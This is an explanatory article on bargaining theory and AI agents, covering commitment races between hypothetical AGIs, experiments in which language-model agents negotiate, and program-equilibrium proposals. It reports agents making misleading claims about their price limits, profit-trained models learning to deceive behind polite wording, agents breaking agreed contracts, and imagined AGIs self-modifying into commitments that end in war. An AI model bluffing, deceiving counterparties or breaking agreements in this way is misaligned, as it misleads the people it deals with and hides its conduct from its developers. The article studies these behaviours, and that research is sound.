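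An ordinary party does not help itself by revealing that it is ordinary. Levin (2006) writes in the lecture notes *Bargaining and Reputation* that doing so "basically means admitting defeat". If B shows that it is ordinary while A may still be stubborn, A holds out for 60 and B soon gives in. The same logic applies to Coase's monopolist, who cannot keep the price high because buyers know that it will fall. Faster offers therefore do not remove the delay. Abreu and Gul proved that when both sides can make offers often enough, the result hardly depends on who makes them or when.

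A reputation for stubbornness is valuable. If A has a 10 per cent chance of being stubborn and B only 1 per cent, Levin's formula implies that B gives in immediately 90 per cent of the time. An ordinary A then expects to get 58 on average. An agent known as a careful calculator is in B's position or worse, since others can be nearly sure that it will accept 40 rather than get nothing.

If the only stubborn demand is 60, the loss does not shrink as stubborn parties become rarer, and it would still be more than 20 units if one party in a million were stubborn. The outcome is much better if stubborn parties make many different demands, so that ordinary ones can choose which to imitate. Abreu and Gul showed that in this case delay disappears as the probability of stubbornness approaches zero, and two equally patient parties split the total evenly. A moderate demand is easier to sustain because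 the opponent gets more by giving in and so loses more by waiting. The parties still need to know the odds of each kind of stubbornness, which may be hard to estimate for an unfamiliar opponent.

### Racing to commit

Each party has a reason to commit quickly, because the first visible commitment wins. In the game of Chicken, for example, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this incentive could lead advanced AI systems to make disastrous commitments. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and it makes threats if it expects others to give in.

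Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the other agent when it commits, not on clock time. If A finds out that B has locked in 60, A's best choice is 40. If A commits to 60 before finding out, B's commitment cannot influence A, and if B foresees this, it will settle for 40. So A has a reason to commit before it investigates B. A may even have a reason to commit before thinking hard about B, because a good reasoner might work out B's commitment without observing it.

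The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war. In the earlier case with a risk-averse B, claims based on these two rules exceeded the total by only 4.9 units.

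Kokotajlo does not find it reassuring that people seldom make such commitments, because a person cannot easily become committed for life, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code. Others might also find the AI system's commitment easier to believe. He states these claims strongly but holds them tentatively, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

#### Would competent agents race?

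Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, replied that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an early commitment. A's locked-in demand of 60 benefits A only if B gives in to it. If B refuses unfair demands often enough that A gains nothing by making them, committing early doesn't help A. Yudkowsky expected competent agents to find such a policy, so they would have no reason to race.

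Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably cope, but he was less confident that the AGIs people actually build would be like that. Under standard accounts of rationality, an agent should make the best response to what others do, which is good advice in many settings. An AI system could learn this rule early and already be caught in a race to commit by the time it could adopt a better one. The pressure to commit early also means agents may make their most important commitments before they are wise enough to make them well.

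Yudkowsky's policy also cannot undo a commitment that A has already made. It deters an A that considers how B is likely to respond, but if A has locked in 60 because it wrongly expected B to give in, both lose the deal whenever B refuses. B may still be right to refuse, since giving in would reward every future A that makes the same commitment.

An agent might instead choose the policy that looks best under its prior, before it learns anything about the other side, and keep to that policy whatever it learns later. Decision theorists call this updatelessness. An updateless agent does not give in merely because it has discovered someone else's commitment. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

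In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto argued that updatelessness does not remove the problem, because the best policy depends on the agent's prior. Suppose A and B each choose between insisting on 60 whatever they learn and staying flexible. Two flexible agents split the 100 units evenly, and a flexible agent accepts 40 from one that insists. Insisting is the better policy for an agent that puts the probability of the other insisting below 20 per cent. If both put it at 10 per cent, each expects 54 from insisting and 49 from staying flexible, so both insist. They then get nothing, even if each sees when they meet that the other will not move, because each chose a policy that already covered this case.

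An agent could reduce this risk by learning more before it commits to a policy. But if it learns too much about the other side's commitments, it loses the advantage that updatelessness was meant to protect. Updatelessness does not determine how much an agent should learn first, and two agents can choose different amounts.

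## Do more capable AI models bargain better?

Kokotajlo's two warring AGIs are imaginary, but AI agents already bargain with each other. These agents run on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Walmart uses them to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Researchers can also put a weak model and a strong one into the same negotiation and see what changes.

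A more capable agent might avoid deals that lose money, win a larger share of the surplus, or waste less of it through delay and failed talks. If both sides upgrade their agents, both can gain from fewer mistakes and less waste, but they can't both win a larger share.

### Loss-making deals

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer who resells the product. Each unit costs the supplier 30 and resells for 60. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, with messages attached, for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu tested a weak, a mid-range and a flagship model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

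When both sides used the same weak model, one of them accepted a contract with an expected loss in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, although it had been instructed to refuse such contracts. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middling models and zero for the flagships. In 79 per cent of these cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from resale. Among the three weak models, the rate was 36 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of these, only Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem at length before it answers. The other two were also the oldest models in the study, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning or general progress made the difference.

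A strong model can also push a weak one into mistakes. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) held a tournament in which five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek bargained over 600 consumer goods. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 200 of the goods, the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest, so the right result was no deal. On average, the models seldom got this wrong. But when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 per cent of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 per cent. When o3 bargained with itself, it never sold at a loss in these cases.

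Newer models still occasionally make mistakes. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers worse than no deal in 8.9 per cent of negotiations when it knew only its own price limit, but never when each side knew both limits.

### Who gets more of the surplus

In the 400 cases where a deal was possible, Bergemann and colleagues recorded how often each model reached one and what share of the surplus it got when it did. The table gives averages over all five opponents.

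| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Good deals closed as buyer | Good deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

Sellers did better than buyers partly because they named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, but o3 then lowered its price faster. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer. It got the smallest share and, despite its concessions, also closed the fewest deals.

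Liang and Xu found the same advantage within one company's models. GPT-5.2 got 52 per cent of the surplus when buying from the weaker GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 mini got 35 per cent when buying from GPT-5.2. Pairs of different models created about as much surplus as pairs of the same model, so the stronger model's gain came out of its partner's share.

The advantage was less consistent between models from different companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, got only 27 per cent as a seller against the flagships of OpenAI and Google, while Gemini 3 Pro got 48 per cent. The agents' patience mattered more than capability or company. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each would lose by waiting a round. In the GPT pairs, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 per cent when the buyer was impatient to about 67 per cent when the seller was.

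An owner who configures an agent can therefore gain by making it act more patient than the owner is. When a round of delay really cost the seller 30 per cent of a deal's value, seven of the nine models earned their owner more as sellers if the instructions put that cost at 10 per cent. In Rubinstein's model, an impatient party had a reason to seem patient but no obvious way to do it, whereas an agent's owner can just change a number in the instructions. Liang and Xu changed only one side's number at a time. If both owners understate their cost of delay, the advantage should mostly cancel out, and both agents will have less reason to hurry.

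#### Real goods and real money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with its employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. An agent with a $100 budget then posted listings and haggled on each employee's behalf for a week without consulting them. In the market whose results counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

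Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. An Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus, with the same seller and buyer.

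People didn't notice the difference and rated deals by the two models as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A person with a weaker agent may therefore see no reason to complain or switch.

People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku, possibly because a stronger agent misses fewer opportunities. But some of the extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku's clients, since the agents were competing for the same goods. Most of the 500 or so listed items found no buyer, and nobody can tell how many were worth more to someone else than to their owner.

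Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the number of sales. But in an international competition by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), which Liang and Xu describe, the way people wrote their agents' instructions was a central influence on the results. The competition had 286 contestants, whose agents met in 182,812 negotiations. The agents' style of language affected whether they agreed and how much value they created, and warm language did well. Much of the difference between the two studies may be because the contestants were trying to write the best instructions they could, whereas Anthropic's volunteers were interviewed for less than ten minutes.

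#### Knowing more and getting less

In one experiment, bargainers did worse with better information about the other side, even though it should have helped them. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models each trade cheap goods such as rice and soap with a copy of itself, in 320 negotiations per model. In each of up to six rounds, buyer and seller simultaneously named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint as soon as the bid reached the ask. In some negotiations both agents knew each other's price limit, in some neither did, and in the rest only one did.

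When only one agent knew both limits, the uninformed agent got more of the surplus. Uninformed buyers took between 58 and 70 per cent, depending on the model, and uninformed sellers between 62 and 68 per cent. The pattern held for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as well as for a small Qwen model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed agent moved towards it. An agent that knows a deal is possible may be too eager to close it. Schelling similarly observed that sophisticated negotiators find it hard to be as obstinate as less sophisticated ones.

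The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 judged their statements about their own limits on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (completely helpful), where 1 means misleading but technically true. The average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3. In one exchange, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice offered it for $1.95 as a "fair price". The judge rated the uninformed agents as fairly trusting, but the bluffs did not win the informed agents a larger share.

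### Missed deals and lost time

Some experiments cannot show how often bargaining breaks down, because both sides can work out that a deal is always possible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew the seller's and buyer's limits from ranges that never overlap. For the bag of rice, the seller's limit was at most $2.10 and the buyer's at least $2.10, so a price of $2.10 suited every possible pair. In Liang and Xu's game, too, a profitable contract always exists and both sides know it. Such designs can reveal needless failures, but the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not force any. Bergemann and colleagues mixed possible and impossible deals, so their agents had to find out which kind they faced.

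| Experiment | Do the agents know that a deal is possible? | Possible deals that they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu, nine models | yes | 1% |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues, five models | yes | 0 to 2.5% |
| Bergemann and colleagues, five models | no | 6% |
| Erdogan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 with four messages | yes, but not at what prices | 30% |

The 6 per cent is far below the 46 per cent that people missed in the sealed-bid laboratory game, but the models had an easier task. They could talk over several rounds and look up past prices, and every seller's limit was at least 10 per cent below the lowest past price. Capability helped somewhat. Among buyers, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro closed the most deals, and they were also the best at winning surplus. As a seller, though, Gemini 2.5 Pro closed fewer deals than any other model because it held out for more.

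#### The price of holding out

Liang and Xu's agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, whereas perfectly rational parties would settle after an average of 1.25 in equilibrium. Under the instructions, each round of delay reduced a deal to between 40 and 90 per cent of its previous value, depending on the party and the condition. Between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible surplus was therefore lost to delay alone. Poor contract terms and failed talks brought the total loss to between 25 and 39 per cent.

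| Models | Rounds | Surplus captured, ignoring delay | Surplus captured after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middling | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weak | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The flagships found better contracts but took longer to agree on them, and discounting for the delay erased their whole advantage. How much this matters depends on how much value delay destroys in practice. A round takes a few seconds, so if nothing else depends on speed, the flagships wasted only about 1 per cent. For this reason, Liang and Xu present the discounted figures as a stress test. More reasoning seems to speed up agreement. When they let GPT-5.2 reason more, it settled sooner and captured more after discounting for delay, while the two sides' shares of the surplus stayed the same.

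Part of the delay came from poor screening. In the equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts, and a low-demand buyer replies with a counteroffer that the seller accepts. The models had all the numbers needed to work this out, but as sellers they opened with an average of about 60 units, halfway between the two possible demands, which suits neither buyer. The buyers followed the theory more closely. Low-demand buyers signalled their type about three times as often as high-demand ones, and high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones about ten times as often as the reverse.

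#### Frontier models that know a deal exists

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the newest in any of these experiments. In their bargaining game, copies of the same model haggle over a single item, and the buyer's value always exceeds the seller's cost. The agents know that the cost and the value can each be anything from 20 to 100. In one version they also learn that a deal is possible, but not the other side's limit. In another they see both limits.

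When the models knew only that a deal existed, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 21 of 30 negotiations with four messages, and Grok 4.7 in 24 of 30 with six. When they could see both sides' limits, they agreed in 28 and 30 of 30. The samples are small, but each model had the same ability to reason in both conditions, so the improvement is what one would expect if private information, rather than a lack of skill, caused most of the failures.

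The deals it then made could be very lopsided. With only one offer and one response, a GPT-5.1 seller that could see both limits took 97.3 per cent of the surplus when it made the offer and 0.4 per cent when it received the offer. This is close to what game theory predicts for money-maximisers in the ultimatum game, but very unlike how people play. GPT-5.1 also used the deadline. In six-message talks with full information, it made the last possible offer in 57 per cent of negotiations, compared with 17 per cent when it knew only that a deal existed, and it usually demanded more in that offer than in its earlier ones. Most models split the surplus more evenly when they had more messages, but Grok 4.7 did not. A Grok seller got 98.7 per cent when it started and 17.4 per cent when the buyer did.

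Full information did not always help. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously. The auctioneer matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest ask, and so on, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the ask. When the agents knew only the ranking of buyers and sellers, Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6 per cent of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 97.4 per cent. When they knew everyone's exact limits, the figures fell to 64.1 and 62.1 per cent.

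The reason is familiar from the Nash demand game. Suppose a seller with a cost of 20 faces a buyer with a value of 80. If neither knows the other's number, the seller might ask 35 and the buyer bid 60, and they trade. Once both numbers are known, each side can see how far the other could go, so the seller might ask 70 and the buyer bid 30, and there is no trade. In the experiment, every model asked for more above its cost when it had full information, and nearly every model bid further below its value. The losses were worst in the markets with the most to gain, where there was more room to be greedy. No agent had private information in these auctions. They failed because their demands were incompatible, and some of the most capable models available did worst.

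The effect also appears when different models face each other. Erdogan and colleagues paired four models from different companies in all six combinations, and every pairing did 5 to 15 percentage points worse in the auctions with full information.

A game about swapping goods suggests why stronger models may do worse when they know more about the other side. Two agents hold different stocks of goods and value them differently. With two kinds of goods, GPT-6 Sol realised 97.7 per cent of the possible gains when it knew only which good the other side preferred, but 90.8 per cent when it knew the exact values. GPT-6 Luna, from the same family, improved from 68.9 to 79.0 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, while the lighter Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Grok 4.3 did better. A model that already finds nearly the best swap can use the extra detail mainly to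 claim more for itself, which in this game often makes the swap worse overall, while a model that had not found the best swap can use the detail to find it. With ten kinds of goods the search is harder, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

### Training a model to win

Developers can train a model specifically for bargaining, and what they reward affects how often it reaches a deal. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 and learned by trial and error from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning.

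Imitation training roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in the deals they closed, but in most cases they closed fewer. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 97 per cent of the good deals before this training and 49 per cent after it. Its share of each deal rose from 39 per cent to between 51 and 68 per cent. Even at 68 per cent, holding out for more would have left it with an average of only a third of the available surplus, down from 38 per cent.

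The 8-billion-parameter seller's share against GPT-4.1 rose from 32.5 to 60.6 per cent, while its deal rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Like a buyer who shades a bid, it lost some deals but gained on average, and it left the two sides with less in total.

Reinforcement learning undid nearly all of this. The 14-billion seller went back to closing 99 per cent of the good deals, and its share fell back to 40 per cent. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which was positive for a profitable deal but zero for both walking away and accepting a loss. The model therefore learned to close deals, and the 8-billion seller went back to selling at a loss in 4 to 6.5 per cent of the cases where no good deal existed. A reward that penalised losses might have kept the benefits of both stages, but they have not tested one.

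Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its reasoning switched off, as a buyer, a seller, or both at once, and rewarded it only for its own profit. A model trained in one role moved the price in its own favour by 35 to 47 per cent of the surplus. The judge also rated it less honest, by up to 0.7 points on the four-point scale for sellers. In one version the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

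When the model trained in both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than the untrained version, and the total gains fell by up to 14 per cent of the surplus where one side had more information. Both sides had learned to ask for more. A deal was possible every time in this experiment, so all of the loss was avoidable. The agents' messages stayed polite and bland even as they made more aggressive offers, so a developer who checked only the wording would miss the change.

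These are small models, and a stronger one might learn to stop before its demands ruin the deal. But the reward gives it no reason to limit the other side's loss. The models learned to deceive even though they were rewarded only for profit.

### Do capable models expect the same things?

The auctions failed because each side hoped for more than the other would give. If capable models shared an idea of a reasonable split, they could avoid this. Work on simpler agents gave reason for doubt. For *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny and colleagues trained agents on games with several efficient outcomes that the players rank differently. Agents that had learned different ideas of a fair outcome often failed to cooperate with each other, although each could cooperate with a partner that shared its idea. Agents that could adapt to another norm did better, but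 a partner could exploit this flexibility.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. The models behaved alike in auctions, in games of pure competition and in games where players gain by matching each other. But they differed widely in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, even though they learn from much the same text. In that game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent.

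The differences are more closely related to the developer than to the model's size or ability, and they change between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, both small OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent among Google's Flash models. Two agents that have learned to cooperate may therefore stop when one owner installs an update.

Models with similar averages can have different strategies. In a ten-round game, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than half of the time in the last round, when the other player could no longer punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds up to the ninth and never in the tenth. Both strategies may be sensible, but a partner who expects one and meets the other will be surprised.

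Affonso found less disagreement over how to divide things. In games that ask players to name a share, the models' average demands against each other ranged from 32 to 51 per cent, whether or not they were cooperative elsewhere. Average demands of half or less will seldom clash. But these games put both players in the same position, so an even split is the obvious answer, and they don't show what happens when each side sees a different obvious answer. The nine strongest models also played only against fixed strategies, not each other, and only once in each setting.

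Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies in 1,440 negotiations, and every one ended in agreement. The models had different habits, since swapping which company's model sold and which bought moved the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. But with ten rounds to talk and a deal that both sides knew was possible, those differences changed the terms and never prevented a deal. In the auctions, the agents each submitted a single price simultaneously, so they had no chance to notice that their expectations differed.

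#### Agreeing without talking

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studied coordination without any communication, as in Schelling's question about meeting in New York. More than 20 models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to pick the answer that a partner would also pick, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People used cultural associations, while the models tended to pick whatever looked central in the list. When the prompt asked for the most culturally relevant answer, the models did as well as people or better.

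More reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When Aharon and colleagues increased its reasoning, it often wrote a longer argument and then chose the first option on the list, which was no better than chance because they had shuffled the list. An agent can reason well about which answer is best without knowing which answer a stranger will find obvious.

Size did help, at least in a comparison of two models. In a game called the Bargaining Table, two players look at a board with discs of different values and each says who should get every disc. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if not, both are penalized. GPT-oss-20B and the larger GPT-oss-120B each played against choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. The students would have earned 18.8 points on average with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. Both models earned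 about 28.5. The larger model reduced waste by avoiding clashes, without lowering its own score. The amount of reasoning again made no reliable difference.

The larger model's advantage probably comes from knowing more about what people find natural. That advantage would not necessarily carry over to dealings with an unfamiliar AI agent, which may find different things natural. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinate better with each other than mixed groups do.

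### Keeping to the deal

Most of these experiments end when the agents agree. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) also made the agents carry out their agreement. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then perform it over several weeks while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. By default, nothing enforces the contract.

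When little was uncertain, the agents wrote contracts that were good for both sides. In one highly uncertain setting, only 3 of 9 model pairings did so, and a simple rule for making concessions did better than the models. Without prompting from the researchers, the agents did not add clauses about what should happen if something went wrong. The agents reached agreement but signed contracts that at least one of them should have refused or improved.

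The models also broke their contracts, defecting in 16 to 90 per cent of runs against a partner that kept its side, even when the contract was easy to fulfil. Instructions not to defect, or penalties for defecting, reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but the agents then earned considerably less. Like B in Fearon's model, an agent that expects to be cheated has a good reason to turn down even a generous contract.

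## Which methods could secure agreement, and what does each one need?

The agents in the catering experiment often broke their contracts because nothing enforced them, and an agent's claim about its price limit is hard to believe when nobody can check it. AI agents might one day reduce both problems by letting each other inspect their code. Researchers have developed several methods that use this or a similar ability: proving private information, making promises that depend on the other side's promises, refusing unfair offers with a well-chosen probability, and agreeing in advance to make a failed negotiation less harmful.

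### Proving what one knows

If hidden information causes a breakdown, the obvious remedy is for the parties to reveal it and prove it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under some conditions, people who can prove what they know will reveal all of it.

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 to buyers, and half as much to its owner. Owners can show an inspection report but cannot forge one. Buyers compete, so each car sells for what they expect it to be worth. If no owner showed a report, every car would sell for 60, so the owners of cars worth 80 and 100 would do better by showing theirs. Buyers would then pay only 40 for a car without a report, so the owner of a car worth 60 would show one too. The remaining cars would be worth 30 on average, so the owner of a car worth 40 would also show a report. Buyers would then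 rightly assume that any car without a report is worth 20. Economists call this process unravelling. It would also make trade possible in Akerlof's market, where hidden quality prevented every sale.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, review several reasons why unravelling can stop early. One is that proof may cost something. If a report costs 15, the owner of a car worth 40 would rather sell it for 30 without one. Another is that buyers may not know whether the owner has proof. If half of all owners have no report, buyers will pay about 51 for a car offered without one, so owners of cars worth 20 and 40 who do have reports will hide them.

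Unravelling also relies on competition among buyers, which rewards an owner for being known to have a good car. A buyer who faces a single seller gets no such reward. If the seller sets the price and learns exactly what the item is worth to the buyer, the seller will charge that amount and the buyer will gain nothing from the trade. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, where the informed party does not want to be fully known. It finds that in some equilibria, being able to show evidence can leave that party worse off than having none.

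Proof works better in Fearon's model of war, where A could not tell a tough B from a weak one. Suppose again that A and B split the savings from peace equally whenever A knows B's costs. A tough B gets 0.525 if it admits inspectors, more than the 0.45 it expects from fighting. If B refuses inspection, A can infer that B is weak. A learns B's costs either way, so they never fight.

However, evidence can reveal too much. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from earlier work on war, inspectors who assess a country's army would also learn the location of its weak point. Its opponent would launch a surprise attack if it knew the location, but not if it had to guess between two. If such an attack reduces a tough B's payoff by 0.1, B gets only 0.425 by admitting inspectors, so it chooses to fight even though it could have proved its strength. If B could prove its strength without giving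 away the location, ordinary disclosure would be enough.

#### Disclosure in return for a promise

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a computer program, that determines what to reveal and how to act, and can take the other side's device into account. B's device admits the inspectors only if A's device is bound to accept the settlement and leave the weak point alone. A's device accepts the settlement only if B's device discloses. If A submits any other device, B's device reveals nothing and takes the action that hurts A most.

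They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each type at least what it could get if the other side punished it and revealed nothing. These include efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out when the parties can lie. Suppose a seller with a cost of 30 and a buyer with a value of 70 submit devices that reveal their true numbers and trade at the midpoint, 50. The seller gained by reporting a cost of 50 when nobody could check, but a device that can show only the true cost removes that option. Every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost then goes through, without the subsidy that efficient trade otherwise needs.

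DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the method requires much more than today's institutions or AI systems can offer. Each side must be able to prove its private information and bind itself in a way the other can verify. A side that shares its code may also reveal its secrets before the other side has promised anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment erases everything inside it. They also warn that agents from different developers may not be able to read each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

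An inspection also shows only what the owner told the agent. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, most sellers' agents earned more when their instructions understated the cost of delay, and an owner could misstate a price limit in the same way. A seller with a real cost of 30 could build an agent that refuses anything below 50. The agent could then prove that its limit is 50, but it would lose buyers willing to pay between 30 and 50, just as a seller who asks for too much does. Conditional disclosure therefore works best for facts that the owner cannot choose, such as the size of an army or the condition of a car.

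### Promises that depend on promises

Schelling advised bargainers to commit to a conditional choice. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Howard studied such commitments in 1971, but in his games only one player at a time could make its choice depend on the other's. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let both players make conditional choices by having them submit computer programs that can read each other's code. If neither player can gain by submitting a different program, their two programs form a program equilibrium.

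In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects, so both get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1.

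Readable programs address the inability to commit. In Fearon's model, B attacked because A, which was growing stronger, could not credibly promise B 55 units a year. If a program controlled A's future behaviour, and B could read it, B could rely on the promise and would have no reason to attack. But B would also need to know that A could not replace the program later, when A was strong enough to gain by doing so, and readable code alone does not guarantee this.

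Comparing programs word for word is fragile, because one extra space in the code makes them differ. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, until one simulation cooperates unconditionally and every simulation above it copies that choice. Both programs therefore always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) relates this kind of program to repeated games, in which players respond to each other's earlier moves.

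#### Too many equilibria

In 2010 Adam Kalai and his co-authors proved a folk theorem for conditional commitments. It implies that suitable commitments can support almost any outcome in equilibrium, provided that each party gets at least as much as it could secure if the others were trying to punish it. In the demand game over 100 units, A could submit a program that demands 60 if B's program is designed to demand 40, and demands all 100 otherwise. If B submits the matching program, neither party can gain by changing its program. But B could instead submit a program that demands 60 if A's program is designed to demand 40, and demands all 100 otherwise. Neither program would then meet the other's condition, so both would demand 100 and both parties would get nothing.

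Such a clash can happen even if the programs can adapt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people's AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing.

| Slot that both choose | Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets |
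|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Person 1 may expect person 2 to submit a program that tries for slot 2 but accepts slot 1 if the other program always chooses it. Person 1's best reply is then a program that always chooses slot 1. If person 2 reasons the same way, they submit a program that always chooses slot 2, and the two people never meet. This can happen even though each program can read the other perfectly, because both people have to choose their programs before seeing the other's. Conditional commitment can make an agreement binding, but the parties still have to settle on the same agreement.

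#### Language models that submit programs

Most of this work was theoretical until language models could read and write programs well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless strings.

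They then had agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. The agents could rewrite their programs ten times, seeing their partner's previous version each time. Some were told only to maximise their own score, some were also told to avoid deception, and some were allowed to deceive. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types spread, a population of honest agents was stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

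Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced the programs with short plain-language texts. One player decides whether to share a sum equally or keep it all, after seeing the text that describes how the other player would decide. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both texts and worked out what the deciding player would do. Of nine strategies, "always keep" came last and "always share" second to last. The winner shared only with players who would share with it. Glass points out that when two copies of this strategy meet, its rule allows either both to share or both to keep everything, though the model chose sharing.

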